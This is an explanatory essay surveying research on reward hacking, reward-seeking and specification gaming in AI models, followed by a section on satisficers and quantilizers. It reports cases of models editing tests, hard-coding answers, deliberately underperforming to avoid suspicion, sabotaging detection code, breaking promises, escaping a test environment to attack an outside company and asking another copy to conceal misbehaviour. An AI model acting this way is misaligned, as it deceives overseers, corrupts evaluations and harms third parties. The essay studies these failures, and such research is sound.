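The game's designers can at least correct this failure once they know about it. If they vary the coin's position during training, running right no longer earns full reward, and training favours agents that go for the coin. The original levels would not reveal the failure, because an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that seeks the right-hand wall behave the same way there.

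### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Moving the coin would not expose an agent that had learned to seek reward, because it would follow the reward to the new position. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it bases its behaviour on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model looks the same as one that follows their intentions. The researchers therefore changed what the models believed about the grader.

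Researchers used a language model to write thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, about an imaginary world. In one version, OpenAI's grader gives higher marks to code with double quotation marks, while OpenAI's leadership insists on single ones. The other version reverses these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each version, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. The documents described what the grader and the leadership preferred but not how AI models responded, so the models had no example to imitate.

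If R₁ is the share of programs with double quotation marks when the grader supposedly rewards them, and R₂ is the share when the leadership supposedly wants them, the measure is

gap = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂)).

If the shares are 80% and 20%, the gap is 1.39 + 1.39 ≈ 2.77, and the model sides with the grader. If the shares are equal, the gap is zero. The logarithms keep the measure sensitive to small changes when a share is close to 0% or 100%.

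The two preferences have to conflict. In early trials, the documents described only one party's wishes, and the models assumed that everyone else agreed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt did not work well either, because models could recognize that they were being tested. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that answer.

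To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure usually identified whom each version had been trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers think its training had not fully overcome the original model's preference for the grader.

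They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, of the reinforcement learning run that produced OpenAI's o3 model. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding habits, six pairings of the grader, users, leadership and European law, and the two directions of each conflict. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party the documents set against it. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involved a promise, but weaker and less consistent on two of the other main sets.

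The most striking result came from the promise task, in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then could not finish its work without it. The researchers trained the earliest and latest checkpoints on documents about honesty. The table shows how often each one then broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
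|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it this. It stopped once it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which a model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator, also produced a much larger difference at the late checkpoint.

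These figures give a rough estimate of the safety margin if we count broken promises as the harm and treat the late checkpoint as the stronger optimizer. When the grader rewarded finishing by any means, the early checkpoint's weaker response to the grader reduced broken promises by 47 percentage points. When the grader rewarded honesty, the same weakness increased them by 15 points. Indifference to reward therefore helps only when the grader is wrong. The 47 points may overstate the benefit, because both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest. Højmark and colleagues suspect that merely reading so much about honesty had this effect.

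This evidence does not quite refute Turner. He denied that agents would mainly value reward for its own sake, while Højmark and colleagues also count models that please the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. But his argument was reassuring in practice because it implied that a trained model would stay largely indifferent to reward, and o3 became less indifferent during its run. A finding from Anthropic, which Højmark and colleagues report, suggests why. Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training, and when researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, the model received less training reward. Thinking about the grader was helping it score well, and Turner had said that training would strengthen thoughts about reward if they helped in this way.

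A model's written reasoning gives only partial warning of reward-seeking. On tests designed to reveal it, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so some of those actions came without any mention of a grader. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

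Even a low score can be misleading. Anthropic documented a case in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A developer who saw only the score might have mistaken the shortfall for a lack of ability.

Models that have learned to cheat respond more strongly to the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to pass the tests by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model shifted its coding style towards the grader's supposed preference. The average shift rose from 33 percentage points before Redwood's training to 86 after it for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention the exploits these models had learned,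 so the models had probably acquired something broader than a habit of editing test files.

The trend during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and training a model on false documents may change more than its beliefs. The researchers needed many attempts to make the method work, so finding no reward-seeking in a new model might only mean that the model did not believe the documents. They suggest that developers could repeat the measurement during training and treat a sudden rise as an early warning, but they have not tested this use.

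### Cheating that spread to sabotage

Learning to cheat can also change how a model behaves where no reward is at stake. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained language model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic where those tricks worked. One trick was to make the program exit with a code that signals success, before any test could fail.

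The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to do worse on tests of unrelated misbehaviour. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, although no grader had rewarded sabotage.

Turner's account of training can explain this result. If reward strengthens whatever computations led to an action, it may strengthen a general willingness to work against the developers along with the trick that earned the reward. But the result undermines the idea that we should worry less because reward is not the model's goal. A perfect reward-seeker would have no reason to sabotage a detection tool unless the tool threatened its reward. This model did harm that its reward did not require, so in that respect it was more dangerous than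 a perfect reward-seeker would have been.

Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but the model still misbehaved as an agent on longer tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated, but the misbehaviour mostly did not spread. The spread apparently came more from the model's understanding of cheating as forbidden than from the cheating itself.

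We can't infer from the experiment how often this happens without help, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks where those tricks would work. But the wider misbehaviour appeared as cheating rose sharply, so a developer who tracked cheating during training would have known when to look for other problems.

### Consistent errors and scattered ones

A model might also fail without pursuing any goal consistently, whether reward or something else. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues gave models the same task many times and divided their errors into two parts. Bias is the error that remains when one averages over all the attempts, and variance measures how much the attempts differ from one another. With squared errors,

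average error = bias² + variance,

and the study defines incoherence as variance divided by the average error.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 behaves as if it had a wrong target. Its average squared error is 16, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0%. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half behaves as if it had no steady target. Its average squared error is also 16, but its answers average 10, so all of it is variance and its incoherence is 100%.

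Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several of them larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers therefore expect future AI failures on long, difficult tasks to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, incoherence is another accidental limit on how far a system can optimize a flawed objective, and greater capability does not automatically remove it.

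In the promise task, the late o3 checkpoint's failures looked erratic or purposeful depending on what it believed about its grader. For a yes-or-no failure that happens with probability p, the average squared error is p and the variance is p(1 − p), so incoherence, the variance's share of the error, is 1 − p. If we treat the task as a single repeated question, the checkpoint's failures were 91% incoherent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty and 13% incoherent when it believed the grader rewarded finishing.

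Incoherence is also a proportion of the total error, so it can rise while the consistent part of that error stays the same. If squared bias remains at 1 while variance grows from 1 to 9, incoherence rises from 50% to 90%, but the model is as biased towards the wrong answer as before.

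## Coding agents, 2025–2026: do more capable models cheat more?

Coding agents are language models that read files, run commands, write programs and check the results by themselves. Developers usually train and rank them with automated tests, which are much faster than having an engineer read every solution. The true objective is software that does what the user asked for, and the proxy is the number of tests it passes.

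An agent can pass the tests without doing the task. Suppose a user wants a function that converts any date into a day of the week, and the tests check 20 dates. The agent can write down the 20 answers instead of writing the conversion. If it can edit the test file, it can also change the tests so that they pass. GenProg's blind search found a similar trick, but it had access to nothing else. A coding agent can read the test program, find its weaknesses, and sometimes reach other systems over a network.

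If limited capability protects people, more capable agents should either cheat more often or do more harm when they cheat. The evidence that they cheat more often is mixed, while the evidence that they do more harm is more consistent but comes from fewer cases.

### Agents that know they are cheating

METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested OpenAI's o3 model on programming and AI research tasks. In one task, described in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program found the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, and returned it. The program also disabled part of the timing check, so it appeared to finish almost instantly.

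METR detected cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which puts the rate there above 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests three possible reasons for the gap: o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, the tasks may be harder, and the software that connected the model to the computer was different. Because the rates differed so much, a single cheating rate for a model is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks were used.

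These rates may also be too low. METR looked for implausibly high scores on RE-Bench and had another language model read the HCAST transcripts. When it tried both methods on runs of an older model, it found five cheating runs in total, only two of which were caught by both methods.

Ignorance could explain the CoastRunners agent's circling, since it had no concept of a race, but METR points out that it doesn't explain o3's cheating. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics chip followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time (on some other tasks, it reliably said its cheating was allowed). METR also added instructions to a task in which o3 had to speed up a program, and ran each wording 20 times.

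| Instruction added to the task | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| The result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 14 of 20 |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. On the graphics chip task, o3 could identify what the user wanted but cheated anyway, so it lacked the ignorance that acts as a safeguard in Arbital's thought experiment.

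METR still judged the harm fairly minor. The model described its tricks openly, and the programs it wrote usually failed in ways that were easy to notice. People who attempted the same tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

### Comparing models

METR had the impression in 2025 that o3 cheated substantially more than earlier models, though it had not measured this. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, but did not give the rate.

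The same evaluation shows why it is hard to compare cheating with capability. METR measures capability by a *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted its cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If a benchmark scores undetected cheating as success, the models that cheat most will look the most capable, and a study that relies on its scores may find that cheating rises with capability even if it doesn't.

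*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) scored whether an agent's work was correct separately from whether the agent cheated. The benchmark gives agents jobs with several steps, such as cleaning data or tracing a fault through a service's logs, and each job has shortcuts that an agent might come across. A program outside the agent's reach recomputes the right answer to check the agent's work. Fixed rules are then used to search the record of the agent's actions for exploits, such as editing the scoring code or faking the output of a skipped step. A run can be both correct and exploitative. For example, o3 had to extract certain records from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands if done honestly. It instead found a file used by the grader that already listed the records, and copied them with two commands.

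The table shows eight of the 13 models, in order of how often their work was correct. The last column gives results for harder versions of the tasks.

| Model | Correct work | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
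| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |

Across all 13 models, the correlation between correct work and exploits on standard tasks is about 0.26, which could easily be chance with so few models. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 did almost equally well, but on the standard tasks Thaman's rules detected exploits in nearly one in eight of o3's runs and none of Opus's.

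Training seems to affect cheating more than skill does. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and first learned from the same text, but V3 then learned mainly from examples of good answers, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning. The exploit rate was 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, and the gap was similar in all four families of tasks. If we treat R1-Zero as the stronger optimizer, V3's weaker optimization led to about 13 fewer exploits and about three fewer correct results per 100 runs. This is one of the better cases for a safety margin among coding agents.

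Thaman treats the comparison as strong evidence but not as a clean experiment, because the models differ in everything after that first stage, not only in reinforcement learning. The V3 figure of 0.6% also represents only one or two exploits, since the confidence intervals imply about 280 observations per model.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner found a similar pattern across a wider range of tasks in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). They built eight settings, five of which do not involve coding. In one, a customer service agent has to give every customer a link for rating the conversation, and it can cheat by withholding the link from angry customers. The researchers tested four pairs of models, each consisting of a model and a later version trained with reinforcement learning to reason. The later version cheated more in every pair, with relative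 increases of 32% to 170%. Averaged across the pairs, the cheating rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training had involved code.

The earlier models cheated less partly because, in the more complicated settings, they sometimes made too little progress to reach a point where they could cheat. But the researchers had deliberately chosen exploits that need little ability, so lack of skill probably explains only part of the rise.

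Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also strengthened optimization without retraining, by letting models reason for longer before acting. All six models they compared cheated more with high reasoning effort than with low, but the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced cheating. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances both to find an exploit and to reconsider it.

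The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model broke the test's rules or went beyond its scope, for instance by searching the internet for the answer. The Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026) gives the rates in *最新安全评估报告*. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%). The rates were 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The differences between the three OpenAI models could be due to chance, so successive releases show no trend. AISI concluded that cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not only on how capable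 it is.

Rogero's survey includes three more comparisons. *ImpossibleBench*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), gives models programming tasks whose tests they can pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, except among Claude models. Cursor, a coding software company, also found that more capable models cheated more, except among GPT models. *SpecBench*, by Zhao and colleagues (2026), uses long coding projects, on which more capable models cheated less overall.

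| Measurement | What it compared | Cheating as capability rises |
|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | Models on tasks with no honest solution | Rises, except among Claude models |
| Cursor | Models on coding benchmarks | Rises, except among GPT models |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Four models before and after reasoning training | Rises |
| METR | Public models on software tasks | Highest in GPT-5.6 Sol, no trend reported |
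| Thaman | 13 models on multi-step jobs | No clear trend |
| AISI, July 2026 | Five models on cybersecurity tasks | No clear trend |
| SpecBench | Models on long coding projects | Falls |

The exceptions suggest that skill alone doesn't make models cheat, because the pattern breaks for one company's models on one benchmark and for another company's on the next. No company's models have avoided cheating entirely, either. Rogero reports that METR, in its risk report for February and March 2026, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode task set. Thaman had found no exploits by the previous Opus model on standard tasks.

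### The newest models and the difficulty problem

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 6 December 2026) reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December. The tracker's reward hacking test covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat to complete what Gray Swan calls "ordinary tasks". *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives most of the other results.

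| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Every model faced the same 25 scenarios and repeated each version five times, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of models with similar scores means little. The headline number is a plain average over the scenarios and doesn't adjust for how hard each one was for each model. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers.

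That matters because a model has no need to cheat on a task it can easily do. Suppose a newer model is much more willing to cheat than an older one but also much better at programming, and that both cheat only on tasks they can't solve honestly.

| | Older model | Newer model | Newer model on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks it can solve, out of 100 | 60 | 95 | 60 |
| Chance of cheating on each of the rest | 25% | 80% | 80% |
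| Overall cheating rate | 10% | 4% | 32% |

On the original tasks, the cheating rate falls from 10% to 4%, even though the newer model is more than three times as likely to cheat when it gets stuck. A developer who relied on that drop would expect less cheating but would see more once users brought harder tasks.

Thaman tested this directly with harder tasks, which had more data, tighter limits on time and memory, and extra hidden checks, but the same available exploits. A typical honest solution took 23 commands, up from 12. All 13 models cheated more on the harder tasks, including the two Claude models that had not cheated at all on the standard ones. The increases for those two, 1.8 and 1.2 points, could each be due to chance, but an increase in all 13 models is very unlikely to be. According to Rogero, METR also found in 2026 that harder tasks could bring back cheating.

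So difficulty affects the rate, but it can't explain all the differences between models. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 failed to produce correct work on similar shares of the standard tasks (11.5% and 12.1%), yet o3's exploit rate on the harder versions was still about 16 times that of Opus. Difficulty probably doesn't fully explain Gray Swan's results either. If Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated only when it was stuck, it would have been unable to do at least 63% of a set of ordinary tasks, which seems unlikely. Some of Gray Swan's scenarios also test care more than skill. In one, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report it.

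Another way to remove the confound is to give every model a task it cannot do. *ImpossibleBench* does this and found that more capable models cheated more. In a chess test by the research group Palisade, models had to beat a chess program that is far too strong for them. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that the earlier o1-preview attempted to hack the game in 36% of its 123 runs, while o3 hacked it in 88% and never won fairly. But impossible tasks introduce another confound, because a weak model may fail to cheat only because it can't carry out the exploit, which would make it look more honest than it is.

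Gray Swan's results are good evidence that the newest models cheat less on ordinary work, but weak evidence about how they behave at the limit of their ability, because nobody has yet published a version of the test with harder tasks for them.

A low rate of detected cheating could also mean that models have learned to hide it. In 2025, METR warned that penalizing the cheating that developers detect may teach models to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol a year later, METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

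Reading a model's written reasoning helps detect exploits, but it doesn't catch all of them. Among the models whose reasoning Thaman could read, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, usually one that treated the shortcut as ordinary efficiency. A monitor that relied on such justifications would miss the other 28%. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known exploits in each task, so a program can tell for certain whether an agent used one, though an agent might still find an exploit that nobody planted.

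### How often and how badly

Hard-coding a test answer and breaking into another company's computers each count as one incident in a cheating rate, so the rate can fall while the total harm rises. Suppose an older agent cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs and wastes an hour of someone's work each time, for a total of 100 hours. A newer agent cheats in only ten of 1,000 runs, a 90% drop, but one of those ten causes a security breach that takes 1,000 hours to repair. If the other nine waste an hour each, the total is 1,009 hours, about ten times the harm done by the older agent.

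User reports suggest that most misbehaviour is small but a few cases account for much of the damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which a language model sorted by type and severity. The model rated about 79% of them negligible or minor, 17.1% significant and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Only 6% involved reward hacking in the narrow sense, while 17.2% involved destructive actions. Nobody has verified these reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than a slightly dishonest test. The reports therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, and they probably overstate the severe share.

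The Chinese news report *美国两大顶尖AI又被曝严重风险隐患* (红星新闻, 2026) says that in AISI's later tests, agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took a total of 19 unauthorized actions in ten of 122 runs, including writing malicious code and using false identities. That is 8% of runs, less than Sol's 12.6% cheating rate in the July tests, but these actions were far more serious than looking up an answer. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that the agents took unauthorized actions online, so the effects were not confined to a simulator.

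Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested it in simulations where its only task was to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did, including supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. Another language model simulated the surroundings, so nobody was at risk. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the results show what the model tried to do, not what it would have achieved against working safeguards.

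These results fit the safety-margin claim better than the cheating rates do. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's models became more likely to attempt something serious to finish a test. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% in Gray Swan's test doesn't contradict this, because that model came later and the tasks were ordinary. A company's models can cheat less in everyday use while the worst things they might do get worse.

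### Persistence

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to cheat. If it has a 1% chance of trying something forbidden at each step, it will do so in about 10% of ten-step tasks and 63% of hundred-step tasks. The rate per task can therefore rise as developers give the agent longer work, even if the agent itself doesn't change.

Thaman tested this by linking tasks into chains in which each step depends on the previous step's results. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, became moderately more common in chains of up to four, rose sharply at five and then levelled off. A constant chance of an exploit at each step would not produce such a sharp rise. The fifth step is the first that the agent cannot check for itself, because the grader uses hidden data, and Thaman attributes the rise more to this than to the chain's length.

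Persistence also determines what an agent does when its first approach fails. In one of AISI's July tests, a configuration error made the task impossible. According to 茄子, the model kept looking for a solution and eventually wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. AISI found no damage and no leak of information. A less persistent model would have stopped at the error, and people might have relied on that tendency to give up as a safety margin.

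Developers can often reduce cheating by imposing limits that make it harder. When Thaman restricted access to files and tightened the checks, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the rate of correct work barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. But Thaman expects the benefit to shrink as models find subtler exploits, and Rogero describes agents that look for another route when one is blocked. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some commands that agents had used to fetch answers from the code-sharing site GitHub, the agents tried to fetch them with other commands.

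The most serious case so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had been misusing an internal system for over two months before it crashed in early July, which is how the company found out. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and continued training, and within days the agents had found a new way to communicate. They were apparently just trying to cheat for a better test score, but they were skilled and persistent enough to attack outside companies in the process. The first barrier would have stopped a less capable agent, so in this case weakness would have provided a safety margin. The crash was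 also a warning, but OpenAI did not stop in time.

The number of agents also matters, because agents can learn from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents rarely cheated alone, but 94% cheated when they could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat later on a new problem, with no teammates' work to look at (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had seen nothing).

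Those agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, which may have made cheating seem permitted. Even so, the spread of cheating between agents weakens any protection that comes from most agents failing to find an exploit. If one agent in a thousand finds an exploit, a thousand separate agents will produce about one cheat, but a thousand agents that share their work may produce hundreds. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Testing each agent alone cannot detect this effect.

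## Quantilizers and other designs that stop short on purpose

A coding agent that gives up when it gets stuck may do less harm than one that keeps looking for a workaround, but developers want persistent agents, so this protection tends to disappear. It is more likely to last if designers limit optimization on purpose. They could stop training early, keep the system close to ordinary human behaviour, or give it a goal it can meet without going to extremes.

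### Why "good enough" is not safe enough

Decision theorists call an agent a satisficer if it accepts any option it expects to be good enough, and a maximizer if it always takes the best one. A satisficer sounds safer, and Arbital's *Mild optimization* tests that idea on an AI whose task is to paint one car pink. The designers hope for mild optimization, in which the AI paints one car and stops.

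Designers might give the AI a score of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that extra pink cars earn nothing. But the AI can never be certain that it has succeeded. Painting more cars might raise the probability that at least one is pink from 0.999 to 0.9999. The AI is still maximizing that probability, so it would use any amount of resources to get the increase.

The designers could instead let the AI carry out any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. This rule permits a modest plan, but it also permits covering the galaxy in pink cars, because it sets a minimum score without limiting how extreme a plan can be.

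Building a maximizer may be one of the permitted plans. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) argues that a system able to rewrite itself may find this the easiest plan, because a maximizer with the same goal does at least as well as a satisficer. A reader supplied an example in which no other plan works. Sally, a satisficer, wants an expected nine paperclips from a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximizer, so that she will hold out for ten and raise her expected total to (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

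Another reader objected that Sally could decide before the toss to refuse the nine. Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer that plans ahead already behaves like a maximizer. That is true in this game only because the target is so high. With a target of 8.5, Sally could take the nine and remain a satisficer. She would also have no reason to avoid becoming a maximizer. Arbital's main complaint about satisficers is that they approve of more dangerous ways of choosing as well as their own.

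### Choosing at random from the top

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. Building one requires a proxy score, a base policy (such as a model of what a person might do), and a number q between 0 and 1.

1. Draw a large number of possible actions from the base policy, say 1,000.
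2. Score each one on the proxy.
3. Keep the best fraction q. If q is 0.01, this leaves ten actions.
4. Pick one of those at random and carry it out.

With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base policy. As q approaches zero, it behaves more like a maximizer restricted to actions the base policy might take.

Taylor proved a limit on how much harm this can do. Let p(a) be the probability that the base policy takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer drops the low-scoring actions and divides the probability of each remaining one by q so that they sum to one. (An action on the borderline may get less.) So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

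Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, where c(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a)·c(a).

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. The proof does not depend on the proxy, so the limit holds however bad the proxy is, and nobody has to know in advance which actions are harmful. A maximizer has no such limit, since it may always choose an action that the base policy would take once in a billion decisions.

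Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely. The best of 100 answers is on average at the 99.0th percentile of the proxy, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01, which has the same limit, averages the 99.5th. No method with that limit gets a higher average proxy score than the quantilizer.

Suppose the base policy causes a disaster once in a million decisions, and q is 0.01.

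| | Base policy | Quantilizer, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster in one decision | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected disasters in 10,000 decisions | 0.01 | 1 |

Many designers would accept this risk for a single decision in return for a much better action. But over 10,000 decisions, the same guarantee allows one disaster on average.

### What the guarantee needs

The base policy must already be safe. If people cause the disaster once in a hundred decisions, a limit of 100 times that rate would allow it every time. A safe base policy also helps with the problem of satisficers that build maximizers. MIRI points out that if people would hardly ever hand a decision to a maximizer, a quantilizer will rarely do so either.

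The same limit applies to rare good actions. If a person working on a cancer cure would choose the right experiment once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose it at most once in 10,000. Arbital raises a similar worry about the long run, because a good future may be very unlikely if things go on as they are.

Repeated decisions can also do more damage than the table suggests, because the harm may depend on a combination of actions. Suppose an agent types digits, the base policy types all ten equally often, and q is 0.1. The agent can then choose the top-scoring digit every time, which makes that digit ten times as likely as under the base policy. If eight particular digits open a lock, the base policy would open it once in 100 million tries, but the agent can open it every time. Designers can restore the original limit by quantilizing over whole eight-digit sequences,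 which lets the agent open the lock at most once in ten million tries. But the number of plans grows exponentially with their length, so this soon becomes impractical.

Finally, someone has to choose q. Suppose 1% of the base policy's actions are exploits, which get the highest proxy scores but have a true value of −10. Every other action's true value equals its rank on the proxy, from 0 for the lowest to 0.99 for the highest.

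| q | Average proxy rank | Share of exploits | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1% | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2% | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 5% | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 10% | −0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 100% | −10 |

The setting of 0.5 does better than imitation and has a safety margin of 10.53 over a full optimizer. The setting of 0.01 has no margin because the top 1% of actions are exactly the exploits. The proxy score improves on every row, so it can't be used to detect the loss of the margin.

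### Tests in three simple games

Carey (2019) asked in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* when quantilizing is the best choice. He treats the true reward as the sum of the proxy and an "implicit reward", which covers everything the proxy leaves out. If the implicit reward is never positive, and people lose at most k to it on average, then a quantilizer's true reward is at least its average proxy score minus k/q, and no other strategy has a better guarantee.

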